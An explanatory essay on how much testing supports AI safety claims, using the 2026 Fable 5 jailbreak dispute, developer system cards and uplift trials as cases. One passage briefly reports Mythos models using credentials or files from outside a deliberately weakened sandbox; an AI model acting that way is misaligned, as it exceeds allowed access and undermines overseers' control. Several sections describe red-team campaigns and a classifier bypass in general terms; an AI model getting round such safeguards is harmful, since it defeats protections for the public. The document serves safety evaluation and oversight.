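A developer who learns of a failure will naturally train the model to handle that prompt and then run it again. The number of clean retests needed to show that the repair worked depends on how often the prompt failed before. If it failed half the time, an unrepaired model would still pass a single retest half the time, and the tester needs five clean retests in a row to bring the chance of passing them all without a repair below 5 percent. The tester needs 29 if the prompt failed 10 percent of the time, and 299 if it failed 1 percent of the time.

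Even a thorough retest of that prompt doesn't restore the original upper bound of 0.6 percent, because the bound was about other prompts from the same source. Rerunning all 500 prompts doesn't restore it either. A model trained on the one prompt it failed would probably pass the second run whether or not it had become safer on new prompts, so that run isn't what Mayo calls a severe test.

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a system that must be shown, with 99 percent confidence, to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. If engineers start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the system must handle 4,602 simulated demands without failure. If it fails, the engineers must remove the fault. One proposal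 was to then treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, and a system that gets enough attempts will eventually pass by luck. The proposal looks cautious because it also gives no credit for the demands that the system handled before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the failure in the count. With one failure, testing must cover 6,635 demands in total, so the number still to run depends on when the failure occurred.

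| Demand on which the first test failed | Further demands required without failure |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

The second test is longer than the first if the failure came early and shorter if it came late. Littlewood and Wright think a regulator should be stricter and ask how likely the system is to survive a stated period of use. If the requirement is about a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, a clean run of 4,602 demands is still enough, but one failure raises the total needed to 9,229. The second test is then always longer than the first, even if the failure came on the last demand.

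For the chatbot, the simpler rule gives the total of 793 trials calculated earlier. If the failure came on the 100th prompt, the developer would need 693 further clean answers to support a bound of 0.6 percent. Those answers would have to come from new prompts drawn at random from the same source.

This gives the developer no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend that choice by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they had on ordinary software suggested that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude.

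Caution is easier to justify for a failure found by search than for one found at random. Suppose a model has two faults, one that causes harm in 0.9 percent of answers and another in 0.1 percent. A random failure comes from the larger fault nine times out of ten, so repairing its cause will usually remove most of the harm. A red-teamer might find the smaller fault just as easily, and repairing that one would leave the harm rate at 0.9 percent.

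There is also reason to be more cautious than Littlewood and Wright, who admit that their rules don't account for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault. This is a serious possibility with a language model, because further training changes the weights that produce all its other answers. A developer who wants to reuse the earlier clean results has to argue that the repair didn't change the model's behaviour on those prompts, and rerunning them helps support that argument.

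A repaired model is a new version, so an old failure doesn't logically refute the claim that the new version never encourages self-harm. An old failure is still relevant to a claim that the new version can't do something, because most safety repairs train a model to refuse, or add a filter, and leave its knowledge in place. If the old version supplied a working method for making a weapon, a developer who claims the new one can't would need evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

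## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and the US government intervened. Anthropic defended the model by citing thousands of hours of testing, while officials relied on one reported failure. The two sides were often arguing about different claims.

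Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking. Fable adds classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Fable's safety in cybersecurity therefore depended mainly on the classifiers.

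### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body) and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking tasks, but several had found narrower ones. The table gives the main results from the system card.

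| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions; partial success on longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about five days on each of two methods | one Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
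| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | no harmful single requests answered |

Anthropic designed most of these tests around tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. The automated attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, each with its ordinary safeguards. These results serve as rough positive controls, so the 5 percent for Fable is good evidence of stronger protection against that attacker.

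In its launch post, Anthropic cited the largest test, a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, the hours were estimated from the number of attempts, and participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. They also couldn't automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

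AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the launch safeguards with single requests. The partner tried known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers, but AISI's attackers developed their own method and within hours were getting answers about how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. So even before the release, a clean result against public jailbreaks was a poor guide to what skilled attackers could do.

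The evidence against a universal jailbreak is also weaker than one would expect from the number of attempts, because linked attempts are not independent trials. If AISI, the two contests, Trajectory Labs and Anthropic's own team count as five independent campaigns, the upper bound of 45 percent calculated earlier applies. Counting all five is generous to Anthropic, since AISI was still extending its attack when the model launched. AISI called its results interim and cautioned against using the time they took to measure relative robustness.

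Anthropic disclosed most of this. It wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and in the launch post that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Anthropic is right that it never claimed immunity to jailbreaks.

### The bypass and the withdrawal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known.

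*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on 11 June. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

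On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

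### How each side read the bypass

Most of the government's reasoning is known only from social media posts and anonymous briefings. The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) appeared, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the issue serious but easy to resolve and denied any link to the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of the standard set by Mythos. Another source,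 familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

This is a reasonable argument for caution. The model could write exploits far more reliably than its predecessors, and within two days of its release Amazon got past the classifiers meant to keep the public from using that ability. Officials could fear that a more determined attacker would get further. AISI's partial success is better public evidence for that fear than anything the officials released. However, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

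Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that weaker models could produce the same output and that no developer could offer perfect resistance. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Officials meant to apply the standard only to models at Mythos level or above, which partly answered that warning. But Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that the government wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

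Several independent specialists sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. More than 40 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that several other models, including a Chinese one, had the same capability. Stamos acknowledged that the kind of code at issue can help attackers break in, but said defenders need it too.

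Independent support for the government's technical reading is harder to find. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi took a position between the two sides. He argued that the request was too ordinary to count as a jailbreak, but he still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down. These views are consistent, because a company might have good reason to pause a product while it investigates a report that later turns out to be minor.

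### What the evidence supports, claim by claim

| Claim | Testing before the release | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop every request they should | already refuted by AISI and others | another counterexample |
| No universal jailbreak exists | weak support | little bearing |
| The classifiers catch most undisguised attempts at hacking | strong support on the tasks tested | little bearing |
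| Fable helps attackers no more than Opus 4.8 does | inferred from the classifiers' performance | weakens the inference without refuting the claim |
| The underlying model can't write exploits | refuted by Mythos 5's results | adds nothing |

The evidence for the third claim includes a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model may have done some useful work before it was blocked. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these runs, whereas Amazon's researchers found the bypass by searching for one, so the bypass is weak evidence about this rate.

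The fourth claim is the most important for public safety. Anthropic had concluded that Fable gave no extra help with cyber tasks because its classifiers consistently flagged them and Opus 4.8 answered instead. When someone bypasses the classifiers, Fable itself answers, so that reasoning no longer applies. The claim could still be true of a particular bypass, but Anthropic would need separate evidence to show it.

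The bypass should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether a universal jailbreak existed. Testers had already found several narrow jailbreaks, so someone was very likely to find another soon after the release, whether the safeguards were as strong as Anthropic described or much weaker. The likelihood ratio of such a discovery is therefore close to 1. The effort it took would be more informative. Anthropic called the method relatively simple but did not report how many attempts the researchers made.

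### Why weaker models matter for severity

Anthropic checked whether other models could match what Amazon had obtained from Fable. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

These results help in judging how much the bypass aided an attacker. Getting code from Fable adds little danger if a freely available model would produce the same code. But the safeguard still failed if it let through a request it was set to block, whether or not the answer is available elsewhere.

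By Anthropic's own account, the filter did fail in this sense. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the bypass fell within that margin. This explanation fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. Anthropic later listed what the safeguards should stop. It treats finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but says it blocks automatic exploit generation. One demonstration against a simple flaw may be harmless, but it appears to be the kind of request Fable was meant to refuse.

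The comparison also covers only the outputs Amazon happened to obtain. On easy code, a bypass that unlocked all of Fable's skill could produce the same results as one that unlocked very little, because a weaker model could match both. Matching those outputs is therefore not a severe test of the claim that the bypass was narrow. A better test would apply the same technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind. Stamos gave Anthropic some support when he told Axios that Fable couldn't search the whole core of the Linux operating system for security bugs, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise.

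### The new classifier's 99 percent

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It said the classifier blocked "the specific technique" in over 99 percent of cases. The figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts there were or how much they varied.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts tested. If one attempt in 200 got through, the measured success rate would be 99.5 percent, but the true share getting through could be as high as 2.35 percent at 95 percent confidence. If 50 in 10,000 got through, the measured rate would be the same, but the upper bound would be 0.63 percent. Only the second result would support a claim that the success rate is more than 99 percent.

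Even a large test of the old technique would only check whether a known failure had been repaired, so it couldn't show how well the classifier recognises new disguises. FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak, which is some independent evidence about the updated system, but the search used fixed attacks.

An attacker can also keep trying, and even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt soon makes at least one success likely. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts give its monitoring more chances to detect them. Neither point follows from the 99 percent figure, so each needs separate evidence.

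When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, although its own safeguards may stop it. The classifier may therefore withhold very little of the output in Amazon's report. Its main benefit would be to prevent people from using the same technique to apply Fable's greater skill to harder targets.

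This protection also interrupts harmless work. At launch, all of Fable's classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it gave no rate. If a million coding requests included ten real attempts at misuse, and the new classifier blocked an extra 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most ten harmful ones. That might be worthwhile if the ten were dangerous enough, but a reader can't judge the trade-off from the blocking rate alone, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

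The government evidently found the repair good enough. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, given without test results. Because it describes both sets of safeguards the same way, it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them.

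### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

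Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a provisional level:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much work and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the method?

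Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

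If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is correct, comparison with weaker models would show a capability gain of zero, and the bypass would be rated CJS-0 however easy the method was to use or find. The scale would thus make Anthropic's June argument official. Officials who thought the same method might unlock more on harder targets would have to dispute the capability gain score, and assessors would need to test those targets before assigning it. A CJS-0 rating would not mean that the safeguard had worked, so developers would still need to record the failure separately.

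The draft does not specify who should do the scoring when a developer and a government disagree. As of November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft and asked for criticism.

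## What else a safety claim about a category needs

Anthropic's proposed severity scale rates failures after someone has found them, but a developer has to decide before a release how much evidence is enough. Running 500 tests without a failure may be enough for one harm category and far too little for another, depending on how rare the harm has to be and how much damage a mistake would do.

### Starting from the cost of a mistake

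Kaur derives the standard of evidence from two possible mistakes: releasing a model whose harm rate is unacceptable, and holding back a model that was fine. After the test, release makes sense if

P(unacceptable) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay.

Let *L* be how many times worse the wrong release is than the needless delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the harm rate is unacceptable. Rearranging the inequality shows that the test must shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of at least

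L × O.

The table applies this rule to two invented cases.

| | Hateful remarks | Help with chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Acceptable harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Wrong release compared with needless delay (*L*) | 20 times worse | 10,000 times worse |
| Odds beforehand that the rate is unacceptable (*O*) | 1 to 4 | 1 to 10 |
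| Shift in odds required | 5 times | 1,000 times |
| Independent clean trials needed | 178 | about 7.7 million |

The weapons case needs about 43,000 times as many trials. The stricter standard accounts for a factor of four, and the rest comes from the rarity of the harm. Even if the developer asked for only a fivefold shift, the test would need about 1.8 million clean trials.

The rule can allow an optimistic developer to release a model without testing it. If a wrong release is five times worse than a delay and the prior odds are 1 to 10, for example, the required factor is one half, so no test is needed. A company has some incentive to choose numbers like these, because it bears the losses from a delay while other people suffer most of the harm from a wrong release. Kaur proposes that developers register their harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before the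 release decision, which would at least stop them from adjusting the standard to fit the result. A regulator could go further and set *L* and *O* itself.

### Kaur's table of claims

Kaur also lists how many clean trials a developer needs for claims of different strengths. In her figures, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable one. The last column below shows the 1 percent case recalculated with an acceptable rate one tenth of the unacceptable one.

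| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 1%, with acceptable rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift 2 times towards "acceptable" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 77 |
| Under 5% chance of false certification | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 299 |
| Odds shift 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 255 |
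| Odds shift 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 509 |
| Feasible with 100,000 trials? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The rows on the upper bound and on false certification are the most defensible, because neither depends on a choice of acceptable rate. Both amount to the same claim, that the 95 percent upper bound first falls below 1 percent at 299 clean trials. "Any number" is true but unhelpful, since a single clean answer gives an upper bound of 95 percent. The developer has to publish the bound itself, for example "at most 1 in 174" after 520 clean trials.

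The other rows are weaker because the three about shifting the odds depend on the choice of acceptable rate, and the feasibility row depends on the assumed limit of 100,000 trials. Kaur writes that public benchmarks support every claim in the 1 percent column, but AdvBench has 520 prompts, fewer than the 915 needed for a hundredfold shift. Every number in the table is valid only if the trials are independent, the judge misses nothing and the claim is limited to prompts from the same source.

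### A report that others can check

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each harm category. Besides the counts, the developer reports the decision threshold with the costs and prior odds behind it, the procedure's success rates on faulty and acceptable models, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and how well the model's behaviour holds up under rewording and unfamiliar attacks. The developer then states the strongest claim in the table that the design supports. If the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer must say so and name the evidence it relies on instead.

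The template omits some things that can change the result. It has no field for the judge or its sensitivity, although Kaur acknowledges elsewhere that the scoring rule affects the harm rate. It also has no field for the system prompt, the filters, or the number of earlier versions of the model that failed the same test. Kaur is too optimistic when she writes that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires, because a clean run can't show how failures cluster.

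A shorter report would serve most readers better. The developer with 500 clean answers about self-harm might write one like this (the details are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of prompts | 500 drawn at random from 5,000 unpublished ones; English, single messages |
| System | named model version, standard system prompt, output filter on |
| One trial | one response to one prompt |
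| Harmful responses found | 0 of 500 |
| Judge | language model that caught 80 of 100 known harmful responses |
| Earlier attempts on these prompts | none |
| 95% upper bound | 0.60%, or 0.75% if the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses |
| Not tested | other languages, long conversations, deliberate attacks |

From this, the developer could claim that at most about 1 in 130 responses to such prompts are harmful. A critic would also know which untested conditions to ask about.

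### What developers publish now

Kaur found only one result across nine disclosures that had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. It appears to be Claude 2's four failures in 328 prompts. Her finding describes older practice, since the documents run from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. She leaves the full audit to a separate publication.

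Some later results, such as the exact counts for Fable 5's classifiers, are easier to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of whether models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios. Because Anthropic gave an approximate denominator, readers can calculate a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4 percent. Mythos 5.2's rate is therefore clearly lower than Mythos 5.1's 21 percent but not meaningfully different from Opus 5.5's 3.3 percent.

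Developers still tend to report results for harm categories as rates without counts, or only in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the results on child safety and mental health as comparable to those of Opus 5. It also reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single prompts, mainly on illegal substances. OpenAI writes in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model "responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to challenging requests". xAI (2026) reports in its model card for Grok 4.20 that an input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The phrase did not reassure thezvi, and readers who don't know the thresholds can't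 tell from it how often the model failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives more figures, from tests on difficult conversations taken from real use. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's additional safeguards. The next table compares some of the results with others from recent cards.

| System and category | Published result | Number of trials given with it |
|---|---|---|
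| GPT-5.5 Instant, self-harm, difficult prompts | 87.8% of responses acceptable | none |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, self-harm, simulated conversations | 91.3% of messages acceptable | none |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, extremism, difficult prompts | 94.3% acceptable | none |
| ChatGPT agent (2025), self-harm, standard prompts | 100.0% acceptable | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5, mental health | comparable to Opus 5 | none |
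| Grok 4.20, direct chemical and biological requests | "almost all" refused | none |

The omission seems to be a habit, since the GPT-5.5 Instant card states the size of several capability tests, such as a virology test with 350 questions. The omission matters most when the score is perfect. A score of 100 percent is consistent with a harm rate of up to 5.8 percent if the test had 50 prompts, but only up to 0.06 percent if it had 5,000. With more than 2,000 prompts, a score that rounds to 1.000 could include a failure.

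A safety claim also needs a unit, because the harm rate per message differs from the rate per conversation. In the simulated conversations, 8.7 percent of the model's messages about self-harm broke OpenAI's rules. If those violations were spread at random, 60 percent of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one.

Developers may publish such perfect scores less often. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card that it planned to stop publishing results from its standard test because the test had become relatively saturated and was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

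OpenAI has also checked its judge in a way that could make a result look better than it is. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had people review the responses that the judge marked as failures in a self-harm test with images, and they found that some were acceptable. Removing false alarms is reasonable, but a review limited to failures can only lower the measured harm rate.

### Rewriting one published claim

The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes the new model as "comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant on every category except gore and sexual content, meaning OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. These categories include extremism, where the older model scored 1.000 and the new one 0.943.

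The number of prompts is missing, but the scores narrow it down. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.981 on the same category. If each model answered each prompt once, the smallest set that fits all the scores has 53 prompts, with one failure for GPT-5.2 Instant, none for GPT-5.3 Instant and three for GPT-5.5 Instant. The next size that fits is 105 prompts, with six failures for GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If there were six such prompts and all went against the new model, the difference would normally count as significant, because two equally safe models would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only 3.1 percent of the time. With three prompts, the chance is 25 percent. OpenAI reported no significant difference, so 53 is the more likely number.

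On that assumption, OpenAI's data would support this statement:

> In 53 difficult conversations about extremism, without our product's extra safeguards, GPT-5.5 Instant gave three disallowed responses and GPT-5.3 Instant gave none. The new model's failure rate on such conversations could be as high as 14 percent, and the test was too small to show whether the new model is worse than the old one.

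The older model's perfect score would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 5.5 percent. The word "comparable" hides this, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. Readers would not have to guess if the table included the number of prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a better example of such a statement. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The statement concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, but it applies equally to harm categories.

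### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance encourages evaluators to report uncertainty but mostly leaves the size of the test to them. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that evaluators quantify statistical uncertainty and qualify their claims. Another 2026 NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run applies to the wider population.

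The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign it commit to evaluations that are sound in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it and reproducible. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer could meet these requirements without publishing the counts readers need to calculate a bound on the harm rate.

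Kaur asks independent evaluators, more specifically, to assess whether a test's design is good enough to support the claim. An outsider who only reran a developer's 500 prompts would probably get the same clean result, with the same gaps in coverage.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 72 document their own blind spots, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Of those 36, 14 justify the levels on principled grounds. A developer who wants to use Kaur's cost rule therefore has to estimate the cost of a failure from other sources.

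Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates benchmarks using 57 ways in which a benchmark can fail and 196 measures against them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more reliable, the average scores of 26 benchmarks range from 0.115 to 0.706. Only two score above 0.5, and the median is about 0.36. The catalogue lists the benchmarks by code, so a buyer can't use it to look up the benchmark behind a clean result. Even a high rating would only be evidence about the test, not about the safety of a model that passed it.

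### Evidence that the model lacks the ability

Some harms, such as those from chemical weapons, are too rare for sampling to bound their rate. A developer needs other evidence for these, such as evidence that the model can't supply a working method.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could take the place of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. For novel weapons, it can therefore argue that the model lacks the capability, but for known weapons its case has to rest on safeguards. Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1. Keeping them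 was sensible because the release then didn't depend on the judgement being right.

A low score on a test of ability is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a high score is that the model has it. GPT-5.5 Instant scored above the median expert's 22.1 percent on the virology questions, which counts against any claim that it lacks that knowledge. It scored below the 54 percent expert baseline on 108 questions about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on ability because better prompting or further training might draw out more.

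Experts can also work with the model on realistic tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from such an exercise with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. But no report produced with any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

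These figures support different conclusions, and the participants' answers are opinions about what they would have done without the model. Even treated as a survey result, 13 out of 16 has a 95 percent interval of 54 to 96 percent. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what score would have reached it. Unless Anthropic sets that score beforehand, a reader can't tell how close the model came.

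### A trial of human uplift

A randomised trial can measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's chances of completing a dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

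Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is fair to report that the trial found no uplift on its main measure. But a null result only limits how large the uplift could be, just as a clean benchmark only limits how high the harm rate could be. With so few successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the models could have cut novices' chances by three quarters or nearly tripled them.

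Hong and colleagues got a narrower range by pooling results from the individual tasks. They estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a tenfold increase on such tasks but little against a doubling. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent completion rate.

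The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the bound doesn't apply to a much stronger model from late 2026. It also applies only to novices. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model because they could carry out its advice, or less because they already knew it.

### Tests before and after safeguards

A developer can learn more by testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that both results are necessary, and illustrate this with older models. They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

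| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 to 75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70 to 75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The compliance rates alone give no reason to treat the last three models differently, but someone who got past o1's safeguards would reach a model that knew considerably more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the questions as a stand-in for testing those versions. They acknowledge that their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance are arbitrary.

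Developers can run this comparison directly. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that, in a test without the additional safeguards used in production, the model had the lowest refusal rate on malicious agent tasks of the models evaluated. As in SecureBio's tests, a clean result from the finished product would have hidden the low refusal rate.

### Layers of protection

Layers of protection can make a very low harm rate plausible without millions of trials. Suppose the model fails to refuse 1 harmful request in 100, a filter misses 1 in 100 of the resulting answers, and monitoring fails to stop 1 in 10 of the people who get past both. The combined failure rate is

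1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.

To support these three figures at 95 percent confidence each, a tester would need 299, 299 and 29 clean trials, or 627 in total. Testing the whole system directly would take 299,572 clean trials. The three smaller tests give less certainty, however, because separate 95 percent bounds guarantee only 85 percent confidence that all three hold.

The multiplication is valid only if each layer's failure rate applies to the cases that got past the earlier layers. A disguise that gets a harmful request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter and the monitoring each miss half of the cases that reach them, the combined rate is 1 in 400, which is 250 times the earlier figure. To measure the filter properly, the tester has to use answers that the model gave to harmful requests. At one such answer per 100 requests, collecting 299 of them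 takes about 29,900 requests. A version of the model trained not to refuse would supply them much faster, although the filter might recognise its answers more easily.

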